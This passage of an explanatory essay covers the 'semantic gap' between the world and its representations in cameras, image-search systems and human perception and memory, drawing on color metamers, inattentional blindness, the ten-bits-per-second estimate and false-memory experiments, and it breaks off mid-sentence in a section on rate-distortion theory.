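# The semantic gap: how minds and machines represent the world only in part, and why their representations differ

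## What is the semantic gap, and what lies on each side of it?

The semantic gap is the difference between the world and a representation of it. Computer scientists also use the phrase more narrowly for the difference between what a program can extract from an image and what the image means to a viewer. In both senses, a mind or machine has only an internal state that stands for an object, and that state leaves out much about it.

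A hiker walks past a green lizard on a green leaf. She notices the lizard because it moved, but she doesn't notice how many toes it has. If she keeps reptiles, she may see at once that it is a young anole. A camera beside her opens its shutter for a hundredth of a second and stores a grid of numbers, three for each pixel, which give the amounts of red, green and blue light that fell on each part of the sensor. An image classifier (a program that assigns a picture to one of a fixed list of categories) computes a much shorter list of numbers from that grid, then uses the shorter list to compute a score for every category. The highest score may go to "lizard" or to "leaf".

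In this scene, the world is the animal, the leaf and the light, and everything true of them, whether or not anyone registers it. The signal is what arrives at a sensor, such as the light on the hiker's retina or the pixel values. A representation is an internal state of a mind or machine that stands for something and can be right or wrong about it, as the hiker's impression of a lizard can be. Philosophers disagree about what gives a state this ability. The photograph by itself is better treated as signal, because it records light and needs a viewer or a program to connect it with lizards.

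A concept lets the hiker treat this animal and one she saw last summer as the same sort of thing. Philosophers have often placed concepts outside the mind. *Concept Representations in Vector Space* (2026) cites Gottlob Frege, who held that concepts are abstract entities, and Hilary Putnam, who held that the external world determines what a concept applies to. The empirical sciences now mostly treat concepts as learned mental representations. The two views can be combined, because even if "lizard" has one meaning independent of anybody's mind, each person still has a private understanding of it, which may be partial or mistaken and which guides what that person infers and does. For example, a hiker who believes that every lizard can regrow its tail has a concept of lizards that is usable but contains an error.

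A word is a public label for a concept. An embedding is a short series of numbers that a neural network computes from an input. The numbers are treated as a point in a space, so inputs with similar numbers lie close together. Closeness in that space may or may not reflect closeness in meaning. This has to be tested, and it was already a problem with the forerunners of embeddings in the 1990s.

### The image-search problem and the definitions of 2000

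The standard definition of the semantic gap in computer vision comes from work on image search. *Content-Based Image Retrieval at the End of the Early Years*, by Smeulders, Worring and colleagues (December 2000), reviewed 200 references on systems that find images by their content. The web and cheap digital sensors had made far more pictures available than anyone could index by hand. Keyword search was limited because labelling thousands of images cost too much, the labels were seldom complete, and for a significant share of requests no label would do. Journalists, for example, sometimes wanted a picture to go with a broad story, or one that would fill a space attractively.

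Engineers therefore worked from the pixels. A typical system computed a feature vector for every stored image, a list of numbers that summarised its colours, textures and local shapes. It computed the same list for an example picture supplied by the user, and returned the stored images whose lists were most similar. One popular summary was the colour histogram, which counts how many pixels fall into each range of colour and ignores their positions. It takes little computation and works well for some purposes, but it can fail on the lizard. Because that picture is nearly all green, its closest matches may well be a lawn and a billiard table, while a brown lizard on a rock comes far down the ranking. The user wanted pictures with a similar meaning, but the system compared only features computed from the pixels. Smeulders and colleagues blamed most of the disappointments with early systems on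 designers who had not recognised this mismatch.

"Content-Based Image Retrieval at the End of the Early Years" distinguishes two gaps. The sensory gap is between an object in the world and the information in a description that a computer derives from a recording of it. Two different solid objects can produce identical flat pictures, and a leaf can hide the part of an animal that would identify it. Some of what a picture contains results only from the light or the camera angle, and nothing in the picture marks which part. The semantic gap is a "lack of coincidence" between the information a program can extract from a picture and the interpretation the picture has "for a user in a given situation".

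The last few words of that definition make the interpretation depend on the user and the situation as well as the picture. The signal is *s* = *r*(*w*, *c*), where *w* is the state of the world and *c* the recording conditions, such as viewpoint and lighting. The sensory gap exists because different values of *w* can give the same *s*, and because the same *w* gives a different *s* whenever *c* changes. The interpretation is *i* = *g*(*s*, *u*, *t*), where *u* is the user and *t* the situation. A program that works from the picture alone computes some *f*(*s*). If two users interpret one picture differently, or one user does so on two occasions, the single answer *f*(*s*) can match at most one of the interpretations. The program needs information about *u* and *t*, which neither a sharper camera nor a better *f* would provide. This is why the review emphasized interaction with the user and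 sources outside the image, such as the text around it, so heavily.

Giunchiglia and Bagchi (2021), in *Object Recognition as Classification via Visual Properties*, describe the semantic gap as sitting on top of the sensory gap. In their example, a florist wears smart glasses in a nursery. The sensory gap arises because the glasses record each daisy from one side at a time, partly hidden by other plants. The semantic gap arises because the florist may want the plant identified as a daisy, a member of the order Asterales, a particular species, or daisy number 123 in an experiment. The right answer depends on the florist's purpose, which the image does not determine.

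The width of the gap depends on the image collection. Smeulders and colleagues call a domain narrow when its images have "limited and predictable variability in all relevant aspects of [their] appearance". Lithographs are an example, since people photograph them from the front, under white light, with nothing in the way. Frontal portraits against a plain background are another. Faces differ, but only within limits of geometry and colour, so an engineer can build a model of faces and fit it to each picture. If the faces come from a street crowd, lighting, viewpoint and obstructions also vary, and the domain is wider.

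A broad domain has "unlimited and unpredictable variability in its appearance even for the same semantic meaning", and the broadest collection in 2000 was the internet. A single image in such a domain can also have several interpretations, so no description of it is complete. A domain-specific model of the kind that works for faces would need an enormous number of variables. In the review's example, a search for sunsets may reduce to a search for a large orange disc near the centre of the picture, but lamps, which sound no harder to a layperson, come in too many designs for any such shortcut. A system could therefore do well on some queries without coming any closer to capturing meaning in general, and a good score on one collection was weak evidence of how it would do on another.

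These systems are long out of date, as Smeulders and colleagues expected. They wrote that learning from large sets of images was inevitable if systems were to deliver meaning to users, and learning has since replaced most hand-chosen features. Their definition still applies because it mentions no particular features. It helps, though, to think of the gap as a series of levels. In *Mind the Gap*, Hare, Lewis and colleagues described it as a hierarchy from the raw media up to a full semantic understanding of the content. In that hierarchy, the label "lizard" from a classifier is well above the pixels but still some way below what the picture means to a hiker who has looked for that species all week.

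### The wider sense

Fausto Giunchiglia, a computer scientist at the University of Trento, and his group teach the phrase in a wider sense, as the difference between the world and a person's mental representation of it, with no camera or program involved. Giunchiglia and Leonardo Javier Malcotti teach Trento's *Computational Logic* course, which presents logic as a way of modelling data and knowledge. The wider sense suits such a course because anyone who writes a formal model of a hospital or a railway has to decide what to leave out.

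The first property that follows from the definition is partiality. A representation leaves out some of what it represents, because nobody can capture every aspect of what they observe. DataScientia Foundation's *Handout 1 solutions v2*, a set of worked answers, describes this as partly an advantage, because selecting the right key features keeps reasoning simple and still gives a reasonable approximation of the real world.

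Because every representation is selective, a person can represent the same situation in many ways, depending on place, time and purpose. *Towards Visual Semantics* (Giunchiglia, Erculiani and Passerini, 2021) describes someone who sees two things moving in the distance and, as they get closer, makes out two persons. The next day she again sees two persons, who come close enough for her to recognise her friends Karl and Frank, whom she tells apart by their hair. In this example, "person", "man" and "Karl" are different concepts that describe the same piece of reality, seen at different moments and in different detail.

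Representations are also subjective, meaning that each depends on an individual's viewpoint and aims. Giunchiglia and Bagchi call this the egocentric point of view, and conclude from it that recognition cannot be one general-purpose process. The remaining property is consistency, which two representations may have or lack. In an example from *Egocentric Hierarchical Visual Semantics* (2023), a musician can name the instrument in a picture and a non-musician can say only that it is a stringed instrument, so their descriptions differ without conflicting.

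The handout goes further and claims that two people can hardly ever produce the same mental representation of what they observe. This conclusion depends on people differing in perception, experience and goals, which they surely do. The handout's other reason, that nobody can capture everything, is not enough, because two observers could leave out the same things, as two identical cameras side by side very nearly do. Experiments are needed to find out how large the differences in representation are and whether they matter for a given task, because the definition cannot settle this.

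### Four differences that share the name

Writers on the semantic gap switch between several comparisons, often without saying so. Four are worth keeping apart, partly because different changes would narrow the gap in each case.

| Difference between | With the lizard | What would reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| The world and a signal | The leaf hides the hind legs from the lens | A second picture from another side |
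| A signal and its interpretation | The same pixels could serve a search for reptiles or for a restful green background | Knowledge of what the user wants |
| One observer and another | The reptile keeper sees a young anole, her companion a lizard | Shared experience, or a conversation |
| What someone perceives and the words for it | The keeper would know this animal again but cannot describe what marks it out | More words, or a picture |

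The definitions from 2000 separate the sensory gap, between the world and the signal, from the semantic gap, between the signal and its interpretation. The Trento definition covers the whole distance from the world to the person in one step, and the difference between observers follows from it.

The observer on one side of the gap may be a machine. In *Revealing the Gap in Human and VLM Scene Description through Counterfactual Semantic Saliency*, Wen, Madinei and Eckstein (2026) compared people with 19 vision-language models, which take in pictures and produce text. They used 307 natural scenes and 1,306 altered versions, and defined the most important object in a scene as the one that changed the description's meaning most when altered. Compared with 16,603 human responses, the models depended too much on how large, central and visually conspicuous an object was, and too little on whether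 there were people in the scene. So the gap remains even in systems that can write a fluent caption. Because the experiment compares descriptions, it cannot fully distinguish between what a model extracted from the picture and what it put into the sentence.

Some later authors use "semantic gap" to mean that last step, from perception to words. *Aligning Visual and Lexical Semantics* (2022) recasts the problem as a many-to-many mapping between what people recognise by sight and the words they use for it. Its example is the koto, a Japanese stringed instrument, which an expert can perceive as a gakuso, a chikuso, a zokuso or a tagenso. Giunchiglia and colleagues similarly assign one kind of concept to recognising things and another to describing them. This emphasis on words changes the definition of 2000, in which an interpretation "for a user" need not be verbal. Smeulders and colleagues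 opened their review with pictures that, in their view, no words can convey.

Some large-scale evidence suggests that sight and language sort the world differently. *Billions of Sketches Reveal Hidden Cultural Variation in Human Concepts* (2026) found that people's drawings of a single concept often fall into several distinct clusters. Drawings of pizza, for example, split into slices and whole pies. For concepts that split this way, the analysis took one cluster and ranked all the others, across all concepts, by how similar they looked to it. The most similar cluster belonged to the same concept in only 6.3% of cases, and on average the first cluster from the same concept appeared about 9% of the way down the list. So a word often groups together things that look quite different. The drawings are weaker evidence of how any one person represents a concept, since someone who draws a slice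 when asked for a pizza will still recognise a whole one.

### Why partial does not mean false

Two representations can differ without either being wrong, so a gap between them is not necessarily an error. Suppose the hiker's companion sees the leaf and misses the lizard. If his representation amounts to "there is a leaf", it is partial but true, because it leaves open whether anything is on the leaf. If it amounts to "there is a leaf with nothing on it", it is false.

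Logicians' standard way to make this exact is to consider the set *R* of all possible situations that fit what a representation conveys. The representation is partial if *R* has more than one member, and it is true if the actual situation is one of them. "There is a lizard on the leaf" fits many situations, in which the lizard may be an anole or a gecko and the time may be noon or dusk. "There is a young anole on the leaf" fits only some of these situations, so the keeper's representation is more detailed than her companion's, and both can be true. The same is true of the musician's and the non-musician's representations. In other cases the sets overlap but neither contains the other, as when one person registers only that the animal is green and another registers only that it is alive.

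Two representations are consistent if their sets share at least one situation. Two true representations are always consistent, because the actual situation belongs to both sets. But consistent representations can both be false. If both hikers mistake a curled dead leaf for a lizard, they are both wrong even though they agree completely.

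## What does human perception leave out?

A hiker who notices a lizard but not its toes has lost most of the information in the scene before she could choose what to look at. Her eyes absorb only some of the light that reaches them, and her optic nerves carry only some of what the receptors register. She attends to part of what the nerves carry, and can tell her companion about even less. If her receptors miss a difference, no later stage can recover it from that glance. The losses at later stages depend more on what she is doing than the early losses do.

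### From a spectrum to three numbers

Human eyes respond to light with wavelengths between roughly 400 and 700 nanometres (billionths of a metre). The leaf also reflects infrared, which the hiker doesn't see. A physicist would describe the visible light from one spot on the leaf by its spectrum, the amount of power at each wavelength.

The hiker's eyes reduce that spectrum to three numbers. Daylight vision depends on three kinds of cone, receptors that respond best to long, medium or short wavelengths. A cone's response depends on how much light it absorbs, and light of any wavelength has the same effect once absorbed. So a strong light at a wavelength the cone absorbs poorly can produce the same response as a weak light at the wavelength it absorbs best. If the physicist measures power every 10 nanometres from 400 to 700, she gets 31 numbers, which the cones reduce to three weighted sums.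 Many different spectra must therefore produce the same three responses, which makes the encoding many-to-one.

A smaller case shows exactly what drops out. Imagine a perceiver with two receptors, in a world where light comes in three wavelength bands. Write a light as (*a*, *b*, *c*), the power in each band. One receptor weights the bands by (2, 1, 0) and the other by (0, 1, 2), so the responses are

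*r*₁ = 2*a* + *b* and *r*₂ = *b* + 2*c*.

The light (3, 4, 3) gives *r*₁ = 6 + 4 = 10 and *r*₂ = 4 + 6 = 10. The light (4, 2, 4) gives *r*₁ = 8 + 2 = 10 and *r*₂ = 2 + 8 = 10. The lights differ in every band, but this perceiver gets (10, 10) from both, so it cannot tell them apart.

Subtracting the first light from the second leaves (1, −2, 1). The first receptor's response to this difference is 2 − 2 = 0, and the second's is −2 + 2 = 0. Adding any multiple *k* of the difference to a light therefore changes neither response. All the lights (3 + *k*, 4 − 2*k*, 3 + *k*) look alike to this perceiver, provided no band goes below zero. With *k* = −3 the light is (0, 10, 0), entirely in the middle band, and with *k* = 2 it is (5, 0, 5), with nothing in the middle band.

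Vision scientists call physically different stimuli that a given perceiver cannot tell apart, such as these, metamers. Phone screens depend on them to show yellow by mixing red and green light, because the viewer's cones respond to the mixture much as they would to light from the yellow part of the spectrum. A perceiver with different receptors has different metamers. For example, a third receptor with weights (0, 1, 0) would distinguish the two lights above, because it would respond with 4 to one and with 2 to the other.

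A change in lighting can also make metamers look different. Suppose the two lights come from two paints under the same lamp, and someone swaps the lamp for one with half the power in the middle band. The paints now send (3, 2, 3) and (4, 1, 4) to the eye, which give responses of (8, 8) and (9, 9). This is why a jacket and trousers that match in the shop may not match in the street. Under the first lamp, the perceiver would have been mistaken only if they had concluded that the two paints were the same.

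### Sharp only in the middle

Each eye has about 6 million cones and 100 million rods (the receptors for dim light), but only about a million nerve fibres lead out of it (Zheng and Meister, 2024, *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*). The receptors share these fibres very unevenly. At the centre of gaze, in a patch about as wide as a thumbnail at arm's length, each cone has more or less its own fibre to the brain. Further out, one nerve cell pools the signals of many receptors, and its output doesn't show which of them the light fell on.

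Our perception of fine detail and colour falls off steeply within a few degrees of the centre of gaze. Anyone can check the loss of detail by staring at one letter and counting how many letters on each side are still legible. Readers take in seven to nine letters each time their eyes stop, for about a quarter of a second. The page doesn't look blurred at the edges, though, because whenever readers wonder about a part of it, they look there and find it sharp. As a result, people overestimate how much they see outside the centre of gaze, which psychologists call subjective inflation.

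Pooling also produces metamers. In *Metamers of the Ventral Stream*, Jeremy Freeman and Eero Simoncelli (2011) generated pairs of scrambled pictures that shared certain average properties within small regions, which grew larger with distance from where the observer was looking. When the regions were small enough, observers could not tell the two pictures apart, although much of what lay away from the centre was badly scrambled. Thomas Wallis and colleagues (2019) compared scrambled pictures with the original photographs rather than with each other, and found that observers could often spot the difference. Peripheral vision evidently keeps more than those averages, at least for some kinds of scene.

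### One image, many scenes

Each retina receives a flat image of a three-dimensional world. A point at horizontal position *X*, height *Y* and distance *Z* lands on the image at (*fX*/*Z*, *fY*/*Z*), where *f* is a constant of the eye. If *X*, *Y* and *Z* all double, the image point stays in the same place. So a 10-centimetre anole one metre away and a one-metre iguana ten metres away cover the same length of retina. Shades of grey are ambiguous in the same way. The light from a surface is the illumination multiplied by the fraction that the surface reflects, so a page that reflects 80% of 100 units sends the eye as much light as one that reflects 40% of 200.

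No amount of computation on a single image can undo this, because the image is equally compatible with all of these scenes. The perceiver needs some assumption about which scenes are likely. Bayes' rule states how such an assumption should enter:

P(scene | image) ∝ P(image | scene) × P(scene).

The middle term, the probability that the scene would produce this image, is the same for the anole and the iguana, so the choice depends only on the last term, the prior. If small anoles are 20 times as common in these woods as metre-long iguanas, and nothing else distinguishes the two, the odds are 20 to 1 for the anole.

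Some priors work without deliberation. A disc that is light at the top and dark at the bottom usually looks like a bump, and the same disc turned upside down looks like a dent, as we would expect if the visual system assumes that light comes from above. Wendy Adams, Erich Graf and Marc Ernst (2004) showed that experience can change this assumption. After people touched shapes whose bumps and dents fitted a different direction of light, their judgments of shape by sight alone shifted towards that direction. Researchers still dispute whether the brain computes with probabilities or uses shortcuts that give similar answers.

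People can also perceive the wrong scene. In an Ames room, a distorted room that looks rectangular through a peephole, a person who walks from one corner to the other seems to grow. The viewer assumes that the room has the usual shape, so what she sees is false as well as incomplete. A second eye or a step to the side would normally help by adding another image, because fewer scenes fit both.

### What people miss while looking

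Much of what the retina passes on never reaches awareness, or at least people deny having seen it. Inattentional blindness is the failure to notice something unexpected, in full view, while attending to something else. The best-known test is in *Gorillas in Our Midst* (1999), by Daniel Simons and Christopher Chabris. Observers watched a 75-second video of two teams, one in white shirts and one in black, each passing a basketball. They counted one team's passes or, in a harder version, counted its bounce and aerial passes separately. Partway through, either a woman with an open umbrella or a person in a gorilla suit spent about five seconds crossing the scene.

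Of 192 observers, 46% failed to report the event. The gorilla was black, and 58% of the people following the black team noticed it, compared with 27% of those following the white team. In another version, the gorilla stopped in the middle, thumped its chest and stayed on screen for nine seconds, but only half of a new group of 12 noticed it. Each condition had only 12 people, so the individual figures are rough, but the large overall failure rate is not in doubt.

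Even experts can miss a conspicuous object while searching for something else. Trafton Drew, Melissa Võ and Jeremy Wolfe (2013) asked 24 radiologists to search lung scans for nodules, and inserted into the last case a picture of a gorilla 48 times the size of an average nodule. Twenty of them did not report it. Eye tracking showed that 12 of those 20 had looked straight at the gorilla, so poor peripheral resolution cannot explain why those 12 did not report it.

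Change blindness is the failure to notice a difference between two views, even a large one. In *To See or Not to See*, Ronald Rensink, Kevin O'Regan and James Clark (1997) showed observers a photograph twice, then an altered version twice, in a repeating loop. Each picture appeared for 240 milliseconds and was followed by a blank screen for 80. Observers pressed a key when they saw what was changing. On average, they took 4.7 seconds to find changes to things that other people had mentioned when describing the scene, and 10.9 seconds to find changes to things nobody had mentioned. Without the blanks, observers needed about one second. A change normally produces a local flicker that draws attention to it, but the blank screen makes the whole picture flicker, which hides the local flicker.

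People can also fail to notice that the person they are talking to has been replaced. In an experiment by Simons and Daniel Levin (1998), a man with a map stopped pedestrians on a university campus and asked for directions. Two people carrying a door walked between them, and another man took the first man's place behind the door. Only 7 of the 15 pedestrians noticed the change. When the two men dressed as construction workers, 4 of 12 noticed.

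Change blindness doesn't by itself show that people saw little in the first place. To detect a change, a person has to register the first view, remember it, register the second and compare them. A pedestrian who missed the change may have seen the first man's face clearly and then forgotten it, or remembered it and never made the comparison. Observers' failure to report the gorilla is better evidence that they saw little, because they didn't have to compare it with anything, though they still had to remember it until the experimenter asked.

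### Ten bits per second

People lose more detail when they describe what they see. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, point out that the word "car" takes a few bytes, while a photograph of a car takes a few hundred thousand, so the listener has to supply the rest. The speed of perception is also limited. In a 1956 experiment that Zheng and Meister cite, 50 people saw a frame of 16 line drawings for half a second. Everyone could name at least one object, most could name two, and only one person ever named three.

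Zheng and Meister, neuroscientists at the California Institute of Technology, tried to quantify how much information is lost between receptor and behaviour. Zheng went through about a century of published examples, according to Caltech Magazine's *The Remarkably Slow Speed of Thought*, and they did no new experiments. They measured information in bits. One bit is the information gained by settling a choice between two equally likely options.

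Their main example is a typist copying a manuscript. An advanced typist produces 120 words a minute, or two a second, and at five characters to a word that makes ten keystrokes a second. Each keystroke might seem to carry four or five bits, since there are a few dozen keys. But English is so predictable that a character carries only about one bit on average, and typists rely on this: they slow down drastically when the letters are random. So the rate is

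2 words/s × 5 characters/word × 1 bit/character = 10 bits/s.

The calculation counts only differences that matter to the task. A slightly harder keystroke produces the same letter and adds nothing.

The rates for other activities are within a factor of about five of this rate. A blindfold Rubik's cube champion inspected the puzzle for 5.5 seconds to learn which of about 2⁶⁵ arrangements it was in. That is 65 bits, or 11.8 bits per second. The record holder at memorising binary digits managed 4.9 bits per second, and a champion at memorising a shuffled deck of cards about 18. The rate for reading is 28 to 45 bits per second. In the naming experiment, a name from a vocabulary of 1,000 picturable nouns carries about 10 bits, so two names in half a second make 40 bits per second.

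The figure for the senses comes from the cones. A cone's voltage ranges over about 100 millivolts with about 1 millivolt of noise, and its signal has a bandwidth of about 20 hertz. A standard formula for the capacity of a noisy channel gives 20 × log₂(100²), or about 270 bits per second per cone. The 6 million cones in one eye therefore have a combined capacity of about 1.6 billion bits per second. Zheng and Meister round this to 10⁹ and divide it by 10 bits per second, which gives a ratio of 100 million to one.

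That ratio compares the cones' capacity, the most they could transmit if the light varied in the ideal way, with the typist's actual output. Zheng and Meister acknowledge in an appendix that neurons rarely work at capacity. In real scenes, neighbouring cones mostly receive similar light, much as neighbouring letters in English constrain each other, but the calculation corrects for this redundancy in the typing and not in the light. The ratio also depends on where the input is measured. Zheng and Meister put the capacity of the optic nerve at 100 million bits per second or less, and Xie and Alanwar cite an estimate of about 10 million, scaled up from recordings in guinea pigs. Even at the lowest figure, a million bits leave the eye for every bit the typist produces.

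Zheng and Meister argue that slow fingers, many people's first objection, don't explain the low rate at which humans process information. Comfortable narration, at 160 words a minute, reaches only about 13 bits per second, and people who solve Rubik's cubes blindfolded spend about as long looking at the cube as turning it. In *Explaining ‘the largest unexplained number in brain science’*, The Transmitter's interview with the two, Meister adds that which ten bits a person uses can change from one moment to the next. For example, a driver looks from the mirror to the speedometer and needs different information from each. Even at a low rate, the driver can therefore access almost anything in the scene, one thing at a time.

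People may also absorb far more than they can consciously use. Zheng and Meister consider the idea that years of seeing tune the visual system, and respond with a study of kittens raised among vertical stripes. The kittens saw only a 40-degree range of orientations out of 180, so a brain that learned this perfectly would have gained log₂(180/40), or about 2 bits. This example favours a low estimate because it concerns a single statistic of the whole scene. It is weak evidence about how much detail people might unconsciously absorb about particular places or faces.

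The most substantial published criticism concerns movement. Britton Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist at Case Western Reserve University, told The New York Times (2024) that the estimate omits the unconscious signals people use to stand, walk or recover from a stumble, and that including them would give "a vastly higher bit rate". He and Andrew Pruszynski argued this in a Comment in *Nature Neuroscience*, *The Brain Works at More Than 10 Bits per Second* (2025). According to Xie and Alanwar, they accept that the limit seems to hold for deliberate cognition, but argue that the unconscious control of movement engages most of the neurons in the central nervous system and carries most of a person's information.

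Paradromics, which makes brain implants and so has a commercial interest in the question, estimates the information rate of posture alone at about 465 bits per second. The calculation assumes 14 groups of joints with ten possible positions each, sampled ten times a second (14 × log₂10 × 10). This estimate is too high because it treats every joint as free to take any position at each sample, regardless of the other joints and its own previous position. Zheng and Meister would remove that kind of redundancy, as they did with English. Still, a person walking on rough ground must be correcting her balance in response to what she feels and sees, and a count of keystrokes would not include those corrections.

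The disagreement is partly about what to count. Jiang (2026) explains in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* that the ten bits measure choices that change the outcome of a task, such as which face of a cube to turn, and leave out the fine finger control that carries out the turn. The two sides hardly differ on conscious tasks, and Sauerbrei called that part of the argument "pretty airtight". So the estimate holds as a limit on deliberate choice and report, but not as a measure of everything the nervous system does with its input. Nor does it establish how much a person is aware of at any moment. Jiang notes that these measurements don't rule out a faster inner stream of plans or meanings that never shows up in behaviour.

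### Do people see more than they can report?

The modern argument about what perception leaves out starts from George Sperling's *The Information Available in Brief Visual Presentations* (1960). Sperling showed people a grid of letters, for example three rows of four, for 50 milliseconds. They could name only four or five letters, but many insisted that they had seen more. So just after the letters vanished, he played a high, medium or low tone to tell them which row to report. They could then name about three of the four letters in that row. Since they hadn't known the row in advance, they must have had about three letters available from every row, or nine of the twelve. This extra information faded within a second.

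The philosopher Ned Block takes this at face value. He thinks people consciously see all or nearly all of the letters in detail, but only some of that detail enters working memory, the small store that feeds speech and action. In his terms, conscious perception "overflows" what a person can report. Rogier Landman, Henk Spekreijse and Victor Lamme (2003) found something similar in a change-detection task with eight rectangles. A cue pointing to one of them greatly improved performance even when it came more than a second after the first display had gone, as long as it came before the second. Some information about the uncued rectangles had evidently survived until then.

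Opponents accept the data but deny that people kept a conscious image of each item. The information might have been unconscious until the cue made it conscious. Or people might have seen a general "grid of letters" and some fragments, and filled in the rest. Vincent de Gardelle, Jérôme Sackur and Sid Kouider (2009) tested the second idea by putting rotated or mirror-reversed letters in the rows that people did not have to report. People usually failed to notice them and believed they had seen only ordinary letters, so their impression of those rows was sincere but wrong in detail.

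Michael Cohen, Daniel Dennett and Nancy Kanwisher (2016), in *What is the Bandwidth of Perceptual Experience?*, explain the impression of richness differently. They argue that people perceive a few items in detail and the rest as a summary, such as the average colour or texture of a region. The summary takes little capacity, and the visual field feels full because the summary covers all of it. Cohen, Thomas Botch and Caroline Robertson (2020) later had people look around real scenes in virtual-reality headsets while a computer removed the colour from everything outside the area around their gaze. In the most extreme condition, less than 5% of the display was in colour, and almost a third of the observers didn't notice. Those people probably weren't seeing rich colour in the periphery, even if they would have said they were. But the rest did notice, so the result doesn't show that nobody sees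 colour there.

The blindness experiments don't prove the sceptics right either. Makaela Nartker, Chaz Firestone and colleagues (2025) ran inattentional-blindness tests on thousands of people online. They asked whether participants had noticed anything unusual, then asked everyone to guess the unexpected object's location, colour or shape. People who had answered "no" still guessed better than chance. Participants were also generally reluctant to answer "yes". Some of the people whom earlier studies counted as blind had probably seen the object faintly but weren't confident enough to say so. Block's opponents can reply that unconscious processing may explain the better-than-chance guesses.

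To avoid this problem, some researchers have tried to study awareness without relying on reports. Stefan Frässle and colleagues (2014) showed a different moving pattern to each eye, which makes awareness switch back and forth between the two, and tracked the switches through involuntary eye movements and changes in pupil size. When people did not have to press buttons, activity in the front of the brain during the switches was much weaker. This suggests that much of that activity comes from reporting and thinking about what one sees, which favors Block's view over theories that place awareness in the front of the brain. But the researchers could use eye movements to track awareness only because they had first checked them against what people reported seeing.

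## What does memory keep, and what does it rebuild?

A week after her walk, the hiker tells a friend about the lizard. Her eyes and attention missed some details, and she has since forgotten many of the others, yet her account has no gaps. She may not have stored the lizard's four legs or the leaf's veins, but she pictures them because she knows what lizards and leaves look like. Psychologists call this reconstructive memory. A person keeps some information about an event and fills in the rest from general knowledge, usually without noticing.

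### Errors in stories and word lists

Frederic Bartlett, a Cambridge psychologist, made the classic case for reconstruction in *Remembering* (1932). He had English participants read a Native American folk tale, "The War of the Ghosts", twice, then write it down from memory about 15 minutes later and again after days, months or years. In the tale, warriors in a canoe invite two young men to join a raid, and one of them goes. During the fight he hears that he has been shot but feels no pain, and he concludes that his companions are ghosts. He goes home and tells his story. At sunrise something black comes out of his mouth and he dies.

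DePaul University's *War of the Ghosts* reproduces one reader's version, written from memory 20 hours after reading the story. It keeps the black thing and the death, but the canoe is now a boat, one man stays behind because of "family ties", and the ghosts are the enemy instead of the hero's companions. These changes make the story more like those an English reader would already know.

Bartlett published sample retellings without totals or averages, so his book doesn't show how common such changes were. Roediger and McDermott (1995), in *Creating False Memories*, pointed out that nobody had yet replicated his results with repeated retellings. When the delays were short, people's recall of prose, including this tale, improved from one test to the next. Erik Bergman and Roediger (1999) replicated Bartlett's result, with delays of up to six months, and found that the distortions grew over time.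 Bartlett never claimed that accurate recall was impossible.

Roediger and McDermott got large and regular errors from much simpler material. In their first experiment, 36 students heard six lists of 12 words. The words in each list were all associated with one missing word, as *bed*, *rest* and *awake* are with *sleep*. Told not to guess, the students recalled 65% of the words they had heard, but also wrote down the missing word for 40% of the lists. Other wrong words appeared for only 14% of the lists. On a later recognition test, the students accepted as heard 86% of the words from the lists, 84% of the missing words and 2% of unrelated words.

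In the second experiment, with 30 students and lists of 15 words, false recall rose to 55%, higher than the 47% recall rate for words from the middle of a list. When students accepted a word on the recognition test, they also had to say whether they remembered hearing it or merely knew that it had been there. For lists they had already tried to recall, they said they remembered hearing 72% of the missing words they accepted, the same proportion as for words that had been on the list.

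The lists were not typical of what people have to remember. Roediger and McDermott took the first six from those that had produced the error most often for James Deese in 1959, and Stadler, Roediger and McDermott later found, in *Norms for word lists that create false memories*, that such lists vary widely in how often they produce it. Deese had found that the error was common when the listed words readily made people think of the missing one. The students may instead have thought of "sleep" while listening and later mistaken the thought for the experimenter's voice. The error would then have begun before anyone tried to recall the list. The experiments show that a false memory can feel like a real one, but they don't show when people construct it.

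### How much detail survives

Despite these errors, memory keeps more than the gist. In *Visual long-term memory has a massive storage capacity for object details* (2008), Brady, Konkle and colleagues showed 14 people pictures of 2,500 objects for three seconds each, over five and a half hours. The participants then saw pairs of pictures and tried to pick the one they had seen before. They were right 92.5% of the time when the other picture showed a different kind of object, 87.6% when it showed another object of the same kind, and 87.2% when it showed the same object in a different state or pose.

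Someone who remembered only the kind of object would have scored about 50% in the last two conditions. If participants guessed correctly on half the pairs they didn't know, a score of 87.6% means they knew the answer for about three quarters of the pairs. They couldn't have prepared by memorising one distinguishing feature of each object, because they didn't know which objects would come up or what the alternatives would be.

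Brady and colleagues warn against concluding that people have photographic memories. Almost every object was of a different kind, which reduces confusion between them, and choosing between two pictures is easier than describing one from memory. The researchers estimate that participants needed at least 17.8 bits per object to perform as they did, including 4 bits for details beyond the kind of object. People may have stored much more, since the estimate covers only what they needed to tell the pictures apart, but the test required only a tiny fraction of what a photograph contains.

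Cunningham, Yassa and Egeth (2015), in *Massive memory revisited*, ran a similar study with 28 people and 910 different pictures. Participants scored 88%, 75% and 73% in the same three conditions. In a second test, participants saw one picture at a time, judged whether it was old or new, and recognised only 60% of the old ones. Cunningham and colleagues argue that this test shows a lack of detail in memory that the test with pairs misses. When the new pictures closely resembled old ones, scores fell by 32% and 38% in the single-picture test, but by only 14% and 17% in the test with pairs.

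Most of that contrast comes from the scoring. Guessing earns 50% with pairs but zero on the adjusted score used for single pictures. The scores with pairs are 38, 25 and 23 points above the guessing level, so the second and third are 34% and 39% lower than the first, about the same drops as in the other test. The lower scores themselves are better evidence of a limit. Corrected for guessing, they show that these participants knew the answer for only about half of the closely matched pairs, even though they had seen far fewer pictures than Brady's participants.

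Prior knowledge also affects how much people can remember. Roy Shoval, Nurit Gronau and Tal Makovski found that people's huge capacity for remembering pictures depends largely on the pictures being meaningful, as the Psychonomic Society's *Visual long-term memory is massive, but only if the memories are meaningful* reports. Chess shows the effect of knowledge more precisely. Fernand Gobet and Herbert Simon (1996) showed players a position for a few seconds and then had them rebuild it on an empty board. Amateurs placed about five pieces correctly, while grandmasters placed nearly all of them. When the pieces were shuffled at random, most of the grandmasters' advantage disappeared. Their advantage evidently comes mostly from knowing how pieces tend to stand in real games, which lets them store less about each position, rather than from having a much larger memory.

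### The least error for a given amount of storage

Rate-distortion theory, a branch of information theory, describes this trade-off between storage and accuracy. The rate is the number of bits stored per item, and the distortion is the average error in what someone can rebuild from those bits. For any rate, no storage method can reduce the distortion below a certain minimum.

Suppose the lizards along the hiker's trail average 10 centimetres in length, with a variance of 4 (the variance is the average squared distance from the mean). If she stores nothing about a particular lizard and always answers "10", her average squared error is 4. If the lengths follow a bell curve, the least possible error with *R* bits per lizard is

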